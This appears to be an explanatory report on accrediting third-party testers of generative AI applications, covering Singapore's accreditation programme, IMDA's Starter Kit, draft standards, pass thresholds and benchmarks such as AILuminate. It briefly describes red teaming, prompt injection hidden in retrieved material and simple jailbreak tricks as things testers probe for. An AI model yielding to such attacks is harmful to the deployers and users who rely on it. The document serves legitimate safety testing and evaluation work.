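# Accreditation of third-party testers for generative AI safety evaluations

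## What it means to accredit an AI tester

Companies now use generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request, in customer-service chatbots, hiring tools and hospital reference systems. The organisation that puts such a product into use, called its deployer, usually pays for any safety test. Because testing takes specialised skill, deployers often hire a third-party tester, a firm that neither built the system nor runs it. Accreditation is formal recognition that such a firm is competent to do specified kinds of test. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), which it describes as the first such programme in Asia. The foundation accredited its first five firms in October 2026.

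The programme responds to a practical complaint from deployers. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026), Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, said that the government wants deployers to get proper testing and that they naturally reply, "who can I trust as a tester?" Suppose an insurer wants an outside test of its claims chatbot, and two firms bid. One would write questions like those real claimants ask and read the answers closely. The other would run a list of prompts from the internet through a script and count the refusals. Both would report percentages, and an insurer without testers of its own would struggle to tell which report was worth the money. A few months without problems after launch wouldn't settle the question either, because a flaw may not have surfaced yet. According to EDB's *New Singapore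 scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), a notice from the country's Economic Development Board, the foundation attributed the difficulty to the lack of a clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, and added that technical testers are in short supply.

The insurer is trying to buy assurance, which is evidence that a system meets stated requirements, in a form that other people can rely on.

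### Testing, certification and accreditation

"Certify" and "accredit" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. The EDB headline, for example, uses "certifying" for a Singapore scheme that accredits firms. Toys illustrate the difference.

A company that imports painted wooden trains into the United States must send them to an outside laboratory for testing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, requires this, and the laboratory measures, for example, the lead in the paint. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations publish for this field, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The result is a finding about the trains, such as the amount of lead in parts per million.

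Someone must then state that the trains meet the rule. If an independent body makes that statement, it is certification. American toy law uses the word more loosely. Under the rules in CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory*, the importer itself issues a "Children's Product Certificate" based on passing test results. In the international vocabulary this is a declaration, because the importer is vouching for trains it sells.

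ISO/IEC defines accreditation as a formal demonstration that a laboratory or other body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific activities. The CPSC accepts a laboratory only if it is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, assessors check the laboratory's technical competence in particular test methods and whether its management can resist commercial and financial pressure. ANAB, an American accreditation body, notes that a toy-testing laboratory's scope of accreditation, the list of services for which assessors have found it competent, must identify the specific test. Accreditation to test for lead therefore doesn't show that a laboratory can test for phthalates, a family of plastic softeners.

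Accreditation gives readers some reason to believe an AI tester, but it is not a judgement on the systems tested. An accredited toy laboratory, similarly, may fail every toy it receives. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a description that predates the launch, states that accreditation does not guarantee or certify that a system is completely safe, and that the organisation buying the test remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk. Testers sometimes claim more for accreditation. At a Singapore event in May 2026, April Chin of the testing firm Resaro said that it brings evidence of how an AI product was built and "how it will perform in the real world", according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That evidence has to come from the tests.

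### Who counts as a third party

A toy maker that checks the paint on its own trains is a first party. A shop chain that checks the trains before stocking them is a second party, because it has an interest in them as a user. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups as second parties, along with regulators who enforce product law on consumers' behalf. A third party is independent of whoever provides the object being assessed and has no interest in it as a user.

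Being an outside company is therefore not enough to make a tester a third party. Under the same definitions, a consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work. In AI testing, a contractor who sits with the product team, tries the attacks the team suggests and hands over notes for the team to edit may be doing valuable work, but it is first-party work.

US toy law, as CPSC summarises it, defines a third-party laboratory as one that the manufacturer does not own, manage or control. The manufacturer can still pay the laboratory, and routinely does. Even a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify if it is "firewalled". The Commission must find that using it would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent laboratory, and the laboratory must immediately report any attempt to influence its results. These rules suggest that the main concern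 is pressure on the result, and that ownership is only a rough proxy for it. A tester can be legally independent of a deployer and still want next year's contract. ISO/IEC therefore define impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, separately from independence.

### Who accredits the accreditor

The importer trusts the laboratory because ANAB has assessed it, and has reason to trust ANAB because other accreditors assess it. ANAB's *International Recognition* cites peer assessments of its compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Those assessments support an agreement under which members recognise each other's accreditations across borders. Since 1 January 2026, the agreement has been run by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which replaced two older organisations, one mainly for laboratories and the other for certifiers.

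No higher body oversees the accreditors, so they inspect one another. This works as long as each of them has more to lose from a lax member than from an awkward inspection.

The Singapore Accreditation Council belongs to this circle, and reported in January that it had full membership of the new organisation (SAC, 2026). AI TAP accreditations, however, come from the AI Verify Foundation. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditor's authority may derive from government, contracts, market acceptance or a scheme owner, so the foundation can fairly call its work accreditation. But in its description of the programme, the foundation mentions neither ISO/IEC 17011 nor any peer evaluation of itself. On those published terms, an AI TAP accreditation rests on the foundation's own judgement and its tie to a government agency. That may be enough for a deployer in Singapore, but a buyer abroad has less to rely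 on than the toy importer has.

### Testing an application is different from testing a model

A generative AI product also differs from a toy, and the first difficulty is defining what to test. Most of these products rely on a language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, likens the model to a core engine and treats the application as the complete product built around it. The rest of the product includes the developer's standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, documents that the application can search, and tools that let it take actions such as issuing a refund.

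Model developers and researchers publish many test results for models, but these are of limited use to a deployer, whose application includes other components. In one case that the AI Verify Foundation lists, Changi General Hospital worked with the firm Guardrails AI to test a chatbot that junior doctors use to look up guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. Even if the model in such a chatbot made no pharmacological errors, a doctor could get a wrong dose because the search step fetched the adult guideline for a child. A test of the model alone would not cover the search step. It could also overstate the risk, since the application may have a filter that catches harmful text the model produces.

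What counts as a failure also changes with the product. The firm Vulcan tested a retail chatbot designed to answer only from the company's approved list of questions and answers, so even a true statement from the model's general knowledge is a fault. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's report on a 2025 pilot, says that tolerance for error is lower in a clinic than in customer service, and that connecting a model to existing data and processes adds places where things can break. It also observes that much of the work on AI testing has focused on the models.

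An application also changes after the test, when the deployer edits the instructions or adds documents, or when the model's supplier releases a new version. The AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that an assessment covers only the agreed scope at the time of evaluation, not later updates.

### Why a single pass proves little

Laboratories make errors when they measure the lead in a painted train, but the amount of lead doesn't change from one day to the next. The same question can get a safe answer from a language model now and an unsafe one a minute later, because the model normally writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities.

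Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 5% of the time. If 10,000 customers ask that question, about 500 will get the dangerous answer, but a tester who asks it once will miss the problem 19 times out of 20. If *p* is the chance of a bad answer and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.05, 20 tries give a 64% chance of catching the problem, and it takes 59 to reach 95%.

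The tester has to estimate how often the chatbot gives bad answers and compare that rate with a threshold the parties fix before testing. Chance can still affect the verdict. Suppose the threshold allows five bad answers in a hundred tries, and the chatbot's true rate is exactly 5%. It will pass about 62% of the time, so two competent testers who follow the same instructions without error will reach opposite verdicts in almost half of all cases. A deployer who may quietly repeat the test has a 94% chance of passing within three attempts. Chance matters less when the true rate is far from the threshold. On this test, a chatbot with a 1% rate almost always passes, and one with a 15% rate almost never does. The report should give the measured rate and the number of tries beside the verdict, because readers can't tell from a "pass" alone which of these chatbots the deployer has.

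### Three layers, and what each should add

The remedy under construction in Singapore has three layers: software, written procedures and accreditation. Each comes with its own claim.

A toolkit is software that sends tests to a system, grades the answers and records the run. The AI Verify Foundation maintains one called Moonshot. The argument for using a toolkit is that it makes results more repeatable, meaning that the same tester gets consistent results when repeating the same test under the same conditions. A chatbot's wording can vary between runs, so its results count as repeatable if the rates differ by no more than chance would explain. Software can store the exact prompts, settings and grading method, whereas a person typing the questions by hand will vary them without noticing. This argument is based on what such software does. In its launch notice for Moonshot, published in *News*,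 the foundation promised an easy way to evaluate applications before and after deployment but made no claim about repeatable runs.

Two testers with the same toolkit can still disagree, because they must choose which questions to ask, how many times to ask them and what to call a failure. One might count a vague medical answer as harmless and consistently report a 12% failure rate, while another counts it as a failure and consistently reports 30%. Each tester's results are repeatable, but together they lack reproducibility, which is agreement between results when different testers test the same system by the same procedure. These testers have no shared procedure, and a written one is meant to fill that gap. Singapore has a set of voluntary guidelines, the Starter Kit, and a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking (running a fixed set of test prompts) and red teaming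 (probing a system interactively for failures). In announcing the proposal, IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) credited it with enhancing "the reproducibility and comparability of results". That was a forecast, since the standard was still at the proposal stage, and the two agencies cited no trial in which several testers had applied the procedure to one system and compared their numbers.

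Whatever procedure they follow, testers need judgement to work out how a hospital chatbot might hurt a patient, or to notice that the automatic grader keeps marking sarcasm as abuse. Accreditation is supposed to show that they have this judgement, but it has limits. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that accredited firms are recognised for specific testing competencies and cannot necessarily test every type of AI system. Accreditation also depends on the quality of guidelines such as the Starter Kit, because the foundation checks a firm's testing services against them. If the guidelines miss a kind of failure, a firm that meets them may miss it too.

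Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said at the May event that accreditation lets testers prove their competence, independence and consistency of process, which is close to the international definition. The published criteria are narrower. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) lists testing competence, track record, delivery capability and financial sustainability, but not impartiality.

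Even if all three claims held in full, a result could still be useless. Suppose a grader marks an answer as safe whenever it contains an apology. A chatbot that apologises and then explains how to make a poison would score 100%, and it would score 100% again the next day or at a rival firm that used the same procedure and software. The result would be repeatable and reproducible but not valid, because the test would measure politeness rather than what its users think it measures. Testers sometimes sacrifice validity for repeatability. They can make results steadier by setting a model to choose its most likely next word every time, but if the public version draws its words at random, the test has examined behaviour that customers will rarely see.

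### How Singapore got here

Singapore assembled these pieces over about three years. In 2023 it opened a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox for developing tests and tools, and in 2024 the AI Verify Foundation launched Moonshot. The Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025, and the AI Verify Foundation reports that deployers and specialist firms tested real applications together between March and May. Version 1.0 of IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) followed in January 2026, and the ISO/IEC proposal in April. Teo announced the accreditation programme on 18 May. It launched on 14 October with its first five firms, each accredited for one year: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

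## Choosing the written procedure, the risks to test and the pass mark

Before testing a chatbot, the tester and the deployer have to agree on a written procedure, the risks to test for, and the pass mark. In Singapore the obvious procedure is IMDA's Starter Kit, because the AI Verify Foundation checks firms against it when they apply for accreditation. An international document is in preparation, and the United States has published several drafts.

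### The Starter Kit

IMDA wrote the Starter Kit for developers, in-house testing teams and third-party testers, after a pilot with more than 30 companies and a consultation that drew comments from more than 60. It covers applications that use a language model to produce text, such as question-answering systems and summarisers. It focuses on testing just before launch, when the application already has its filters and other safeguards. A separate kit for AI agents followed in October 2026, as Chee reported.

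The work has three steps. In the first, "identify", the deployer works out which risks apply to the application, decides how much to test each one and sets the thresholds. In the second, "test", the tester examines the whole application and then its parts. In the third, "assess", they compare the results with the thresholds and decide what to fix. IMDA advises repeating the relevant tests after a fix. A new filter that blocks dangerous questions, for example, may also block harmless ones.

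IMDA built the kit around the five risks that it considers most common for businesses:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Answers contradict the facts or the company's own documents | Accuracy on questions within its subject; whether it declines questions outside it | Document search |
| Bias in decision-making | Recommendations are systematically unfair to some groups | Comparison of outcomes across groups; changing one attribute, such as an applicant's sex, to see if the decision changes | Model, standing instructions, input filters |
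| Undesirable content | Text is harmful, illegal or against the company's policy | Which kinds appear, how often and how easily; whether the application still helps with legitimate requests | Filters, standing instructions |
| Data leakage | The application reveals sensitive information | Which kinds leak, how often and how easily; whether it still helps with legitimate requests | Filters, standing instructions |
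| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Crafted prompts override the safeguards | Resistance to attacks that a user types, and to attacks hidden in material the application reads | Filters, standing instructions |

The checks on legitimate requests matter because a chatbot that refused every question would leak nothing and offend nobody.

IMDA uses the term "output testing" for tests of the whole application. The tester enters questions a user might ask and judges the output, without examining the application's internal parts. In component testing, the tester can test one part alone, such as the filter that screens incoming questions, or switch it off and see how the application's behaviour changes.

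Component testing helps trace the fault after a bad result, but IMDA also recommends it when the outputs look satisfactory. A chatbot may fetch the wrong documents and still answer correctly, perhaps because the model had learned the answer in training. The same retrieval fault may cause a wrong answer to another question.

Changi General Hospital, for example, had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up checks according to an established guideline. The natural test was to compare its final output with a medical expert's. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the testing firm Softserve added two more tests. It compared the facts the language model had extracted from the reports with the correct facts, and ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to see what recommendation they implied. If the facts are right and the recommendation is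 wrong, the error occurred after extraction. Softserve could run both extra tests with ordinary scripts, without using another language model to grade the results. The foundation considers the extra effort better suited to high-stakes uses.

### The proposed international standard

ISO/IEC 42119-8, *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, is Part 8 of the series *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. It covers systems that take written prompts and return text, so it excludes image generators. It treats safety as part of quality.

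In April 2026, IMDA and EnterpriseSG announced ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 as a new international standard that Singapore had put forward. Strictly, it will be a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects still under technical development. The project had started on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the entry for it by the German standards body DIN. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, meaning the responsible committee had registered the project in its work programme. A working group had prepared a draft, but testers cannot work to the specification until the committee finishes it.

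Most public information about the specification's content comes from BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a notice in which the British standards body invited comments on the proposal. The specification will contain definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing text generators, methods for interpreting results, and advice on documentation. It will cover only red teaming done through prompts, which excludes attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. The proposal presents benchmarking and red teaming as complementary, and the specification is also meant to describe the limitations of each.

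Parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series are further along than Part 8. Part 2, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025, explains how to apply an older family of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached the approval stage by mid-2026, according to ISO. Part 7, on red teaming, was at the same early stage as Part 8. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, an entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, describes Part 7 as technology-agnostic guidance, so it should apply to AI systems of any kind. Part 8 will build on Part 7 and on ISO/IEC 23282, an unfinished standard for evaluating language-processing systems, so a delay to either could hold up Part 8.

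BSI's notice describes current methods as fragmented and, like the Singapore agencies' announcement, predicts more reproducible and comparable results. However, the notice describes a qualitative specification that will set out what an assessment should cover, but not "specific quantitative technical details (e.g. minimum number of prompts)".

This limits how much agreement the specification can produce. Two firms could both follow it and still report different failure rates for the same insurance chatbot, if one asked 50 questions in English and the other asked 500 in English and Malay. Their documentation would help a reader see why the rates differ.

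Leaving the numbers out makes sense because a figure that suits a recipe assistant would be far too low for a triage tool. In the Starter Kit, IMDA offers rules of thumb for the number of prompts, but it too leaves the final figure to the tester. Two firms that want matching results will therefore need a more detailed test plan than either document provides.

### American and international guidance

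The closest American equivalent is a draft from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released on 30 January 2026 as NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists deployers, developers and third-party evaluators as the main audience. The draft's practices fall into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

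This sequence resembles the Starter Kit's, but the NIST draft covers only automated benchmarks for language models and agents. IMDA begins with the risks of a particular application and then chooses among methods, including red teaming. A tester could sensibly use the Starter Kit for the overall plan and the NIST draft for any benchmarks within it. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them useful when time, expertise or money is short.

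Comments on the NIST draft closed on 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators. The network brings together government AI institutes from ten members, including Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its guide covers only automated evaluations of models, mostly of their capabilities, using existing tests. It leaves out red teaming, building new tests and interpreting results, all of which a firm testing a hospital chatbot is likely to need to do.

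The guide is more helpful on validity. It advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, to read some of the test questions themselves, and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards things that are easy for machines to score. For instance, a multiple-choice medical exam is easy to grade, but a good mark is weak evidence that a chatbot will find the right page of a hospital's own guidelines.

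NIST has since published two more drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, which is closer to the Starter Kit's approach. Comments on it closed on 6 October. The second draft concerns uplift, the extent to which AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks. NIST announced it on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

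None of this guidance is compulsory. The Starter Kit and the network's guide are finished, while ISO/IEC 42119-8 and the three NIST publications are drafts. A deployer can still make any published text binding on its tester by naming the text and its version number in their contract.

### Deciding which risks matter

A deployer can choose which risks to test in two ways. It can take a comprehensive list of AI risks, often one already mapped to regulations, and rate each risk for its own application, as PwC did with the bank Standard Chartered in the 2025 pilot. Or it can first ask what would seriously harm its users and its business, and consult the regulations afterwards, as Changi Airport and its testers did for a public chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation found the first approach more reassuring where regulatory compliance was a key concern. It found the second faster, although that approach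 may leave the deployer with decisions to justify later.

IMDA suggests ranking the risks by severity and likelihood. An error is more severe if it affects someone's health or job prospects, if vulnerable people use the application, or if other systems depend on the application. An error is more likely if users can type anything they want, if the tasks are complex, or if the application produces too much text for anyone to review properly. Human oversight lowers the likelihood, but IMDA warns that reviewers tire and begin to trust the machine when they have a lot of output to check.

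The start-up CREX shows why a deployer shouldn't simply copy another company's list of risks. Its software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from their electricity bills and invoices. CREX worried most about wrong figures, then about someone manipulating the software into reporting zero emissions, and about leaks of corporate data. Offensive language was not among its main concerns.

A hospital whose chatbot can search patient records probably needs more than a small set of simple tests for data leakage and adversarial prompts, even if only staff use it, because staff can misuse those records. IMDA suggests that these risks "could be less of a concern" for a medical chatbot that only staff use, and it recommends at least a small set of simple tests for risks that a deployer considers minor. The pilot's testers, however, used red teaming on internal applications where a malicious insider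 could do significant harm.

### What companies tested in the 2025 pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot is the best public evidence of what deployers choose when they can decide for themselves. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA brought together 17 applications and 16 specialist testing firms under five ground rules. Each application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles material such as images or audio). It had to be live or heading for launch, which excluded prototypes. The firms had to run technical tests, not just check compliance with a process. They had to test the application, not just its model, and be separate from the organisation that had built or deployed it.

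Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them in trial versions or with selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. The most common uses of a language model were summarising documents (15 applications) and answering from retrieved documents (13).

Accuracy, including completeness and robustness, was the risk deployers chose most often, in 15 of the 17 cases. Nine chose breaches of the rules governing their particular use, and nine chose content safety. Reputation and unfair bias were chosen five times each, security and improper disclosure of data three times each, and inadequate transparency towards users once.

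The firms used four kinds of test, often more than one on the same application:

| Kind of test | Applications | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | Generates realistic but unusual cases | Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated large numbers of questions for Changi Airport's chatbot |
| Case-specific data | 9 | Uses a fixed set of questions that relate only to this application | Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot |
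| Red teaming | 7 | Tries to provoke a failure | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property |
| Benchmarks | 5 | Runs a standard set of prompts | AIDX ran general content-safety prompts on a health chatbot from Synapxe |

In its summary, the foundation describes case-specific data as the most common method, although it counted one more use of simulation. The difference hardly matters, because with either method testers prepared the material for a single application.

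### Why standard benchmarks came last

Most of the risks were specific to the application, and a standard benchmark cannot contain the answers that a particular company's chatbot should give. It may show whether a shop's chatbot produces racist text, but not whether the chatbot states the shop's refund policy correctly. The foundation reports that testers used benchmarks for general risks such as toxicity, data disclosure and security, but not to check answers drawn from a deployer's internal documents.

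A general risk such as content safety can mean different things for different applications. For Fourtitude, whose customer-service chatbot serves public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, it meant not offending Malaysian religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. For Synapxe, it meant taking care with the topics of mental health and alcohol.

A shortage of suitable benchmarks may have contributed. When IMDA published its list of recommended benchmarks in January 2026, the ones on Singapore's law and general facts were still in development. It recommended none for bias or data leakage, because those tests depend too heavily on context. But even a complete benchmark on Singapore law would not measure whether a bank's chatbot answers correctly from the staff handbook.

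The pilot was small, and most of the applications were internal tools. A pilot of public chatbots would probably have included more benchmark tests, because content safety matters more when the public can use the application. IMDA and the foundation also did not seek access to the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how companies chose to test, but it cannot show which methods found the most faults.

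Custom tests make results harder to compare. If two hospitals each report 96% accuracy on questions they wrote themselves, their chatbots may not be equally good. A second tester could still repeat the first hospital's test if it had the questions, reference answers and grading rules. But some firms in the pilot were reluctant to disclose much about their methods, especially for red teaming. A deployer that wants a repeatable test should settle who will own the test material and who may see it before the work begins.

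Custom tests are also hard to prepare. Thirteen of the 17 participants named finding or generating suitable data as a major difficulty. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but they needed new annotations before they could be used in automated tests.

### How to set the pass mark

IMDA considers whether one baseline could serve all applications and writes that "the simple answer is no". A made-up fact could do far more harm in an immigration screening tool than in a poem, so a single pass mark would have to be either too strict for poetry or too lax for screening. Under IMDA's scheme, each organisation therefore sets its own threshold for each risk scenario it has identified.

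Some failures are so serious that no rate is acceptable, and IMDA calls the thresholds for these "hard gates". For content such as child sexual exploitation material, or topics such as self-harm, it recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. The developer must fix the problem and test again until the application passes. IMDA adds that a passing application may still produce such content in rare cases, so a pass means only that the developer has dealt with the known cases. The law can also impose a hard gate, for instance by requiring a minimum accuracy.

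For less serious failures, IMDA suggests setting the threshold by comparison. An application that replaces human work should do at least as well as the people did. It should also be no less safe than its previous version or the language model inside it. A deployer can also compare it with competing products, but published rankings mostly cover models, and matching the average guarantees little if the competitors are bad. If there is nothing to compare it with, the deployer can run a small sample of the test and base the threshold on the results.

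Litmus, a testing service for Singapore government agencies, combines an overall pass mark with absolute requirements. It has 1,600 prompts intended to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate replies, and its default pass mark is 95% safe responses. An application that faced all 1,600 could give 80 unsafe replies and still pass that threshold. The argument for this tolerance is that most users are not attackers and perhaps no application can withstand every inventive attack. But even one instance of harmful specialised advice calls for investigation and a fix, whatever the overall score.

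### A hospital chatbot, from risk to threshold

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that reads a patient's records and summarises the medical history for a doctor. The chatbot might leave out something important or add a condition the patient never had. Either error could lead to the wrong treatment, so the hospital classes inaccuracy as a material risk.

It then needs a metric. For long answers, IMDA suggests breaking the text into separate claims and counting them. Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in a reference answer, here written by a doctor. Say the doctor's summary of one record contains 20 claims. The chatbot makes 18 claims, of which 17 match the doctor's and one is an invented diagnosis of asthma. Its precision is 17/18, or 94%, and its completeness is 17/20, or 85%.

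These figures give every fact equal weight, but one of the three missing facts might be a childhood tonsil operation and another a penicillin allergy. The AI Verify Foundation warns of this problem in its account of the pilot, noting that a wrong number of polyps could make an otherwise good summary of a colonoscopy report useless. The hospital therefore counts missed drug allergies separately.

The hospital then sets the thresholds. It asks several junior doctors to summarise 200 old records, and they average 96% precision and 90% completeness. It adopts those figures as the minimum for the chatbot. The chatbot also fails automatically if it leaves out an allergy when summarising any of the 60 records that mention one. The hospital writes all this down before the tester starts.

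In the test the chatbot averages 98% precision and 93% completeness, better than the junior doctors, but it fails because it omits one allergy. Without the hard gate nobody would have noticed the omission, because one missing fact among about 4,000 lowers completeness by only 0.025 percentage points. The tester then checks the components and finds that the search step skips scanned letters. The hospital repairs the search step and orders another test, preferably on records that the developers have not seen.

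A pass the second time would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a chatbot that misses one allergy in every hundred would still get through 60 such records without an omission about 55% of the time.

### When the deployer sets its own mark

One objection is that a deployer who sets its own pass mark can set it low enough to pass. The hospital could have required 60% completeness, scored 70% and announced that its chatbot had met the safety threshold.

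The best reply is that the deployer must fix the mark before the test and disclose it. Fixing it early prevents the hospital from seeing a score of 70% and then deciding that 65% was enough. IMDA gives this reason for setting thresholds in advance. Disclosure helps when the mark was too low from the start. The hospital may still choose 60%, but doctors and regulators can see this and ask why a chatbot should be allowed to omit 40% of the relevant facts when junior doctors omit 10%.

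This works only if somebody reads the mark and has something to compare it with. A patient is unlikely to know whether 90% completeness is good, but can compare it with the junior doctors' score. A threshold based on human performance is therefore more informative than a round number.

IMDA's guidance also leaves deployers some freedom to choose a threshold they expect to pass. A deployer that bases its threshold on a small sample has already seen roughly how the application will score, and could set the threshold just below that. The tester can reduce this problem by keeping the sample out of the final test and reporting that the deployer used it to set the threshold.

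IMDA also allows a deployer to lower a threshold after testing if it can justify the change, for example because another safeguard will catch the error. In the hospital's case, the pharmacy's software might check every prescription against the patient's known allergies. That could be a sound reason to tolerate one omission in a summary, or an excuse the hospital thought of after failing. Readers can judge only if the report gives the original threshold, the new one and the reason for the change. IMDA's advice covers when to set thresholds and how to justify changing them, but not publishing them. The deployer and the tester should therefore require disclosure in their contract, and the tester should keep a dated copy of the thresholds from before the first run.

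## Running benchmark tests and stating their uncertainty

Once the pass mark is in writing, the tester can start questioning the application. The simplest way is to run a benchmark, which IMDA compares to setting a student an exam. A benchmark has a limited number of questions and a grader that makes mistakes, so the tester also has to estimate how far a score of, say, 95% might be from the true rate.

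### Dataset, metric and grader

The dataset contains the prompts, and often reference answers or rules for judging replies. The grader decides whether each answer is acceptable, and may be a person, a simple rule in software or another language model. The metric is the quantity the tester reports, such as the percentage of correct answers.

IMDA wants the prompts to resemble real use. A tool that summarises medical notes, for example, needs prompts that look like doctors' notes. The dataset should also cover unusual cases and different kinds of user, including malicious ones. For specialised uses, IMDA advises consulting subject experts. Where real examples are scarce, testers can generate synthetic ones from a small initial set. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes using 2,800 questions to test Singapore Airlines' website assistant. About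 two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's own test questions, for example with misspellings or synonyms.

A metric has to fit both the dataset and the deployer's purpose. Counting exact matches works for multiple-choice answers but not for free text, since two correct answers may share few words. A company that worries about its hiring tool overlooking qualified candidates should measure the share of them that the tool selects. If it worries more about unqualified candidates getting through, it should measure the share of selected candidates who are qualified. For harms that vary in degree, a scale is more informative than a yes-or-no score. The firm AIDX, for example, scored a health chatbot's replies on a five-point scale, from full refusal to full compliance with an inappropriate request.

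Simple grading rules are cheap to run and always give the same verdict on the same answer, but they miss threats that are paraphrased or misspelt. A language model used as a judge can handle free text but is somewhat inconsistent. Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the grading task. A fine-tuned judge is more consistent but may not work well on other tests.

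### AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful content

For harmful content in Western contexts, IMDA recommends AILuminate, which the non-profit benchmarking association MLCommons developed with help from the AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which tests general-purpose chatbots on twelve hazards. Five could cause physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The remaining two, sexual content and specialised advice on matters such as health or law, are harmful only in some products, so a tester may leave them out.

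For each hazard, AILuminate has 1,000 practice prompts, which developers can use to find problems, and 1,000 confidential ones for the official test. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users. Some ask outright for something harmful, and others try an easy trick, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher, but none imitates an expert attacker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model tested became less safe when the prompts were designed to defeat its safeguards. AILuminate also tests only one prompt and one answer at a time, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation.

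MLCommons calculates the percentage of unsafe answers and converts it into a grade:

| Grade | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

To set the reference, MLCommons finds the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and takes the worse of their two scores. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 4% of prompts, any chatbot between 2% and 6% would be "Good". A buyer therefore can't work out the failure rate from the grade alone, and an unchanged chatbot can drop a grade if the small models improve.

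In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 as its safety benchmark. It offered the test in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that update 1.1 added the French prompts. MLCommons (2026) has also announced a testing service, with practice tests for developers and official tests that produce verified results, and a risk label for non-specialists.

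The version of AILuminate in Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit, is much smaller. It has 100 public prompts for each of nine hazards and leaves out privacy, defamation and intellectual property. LlamaGuard-2-8B, an openly available model, grades the answers, whereas MLCommons uses a private group of models for grading. A Moonshot score is therefore not an AILuminate grade, and a tester's report shouldn't present it as one. MLCommons' *Technical Users* allows companies to publish official results under the MLCommons name, but not results from its online practice test.

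### How many prompts are enough

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with a greater number of unusual cases where the risk is higher. In the 2025 pilot, most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens of thousands or more.

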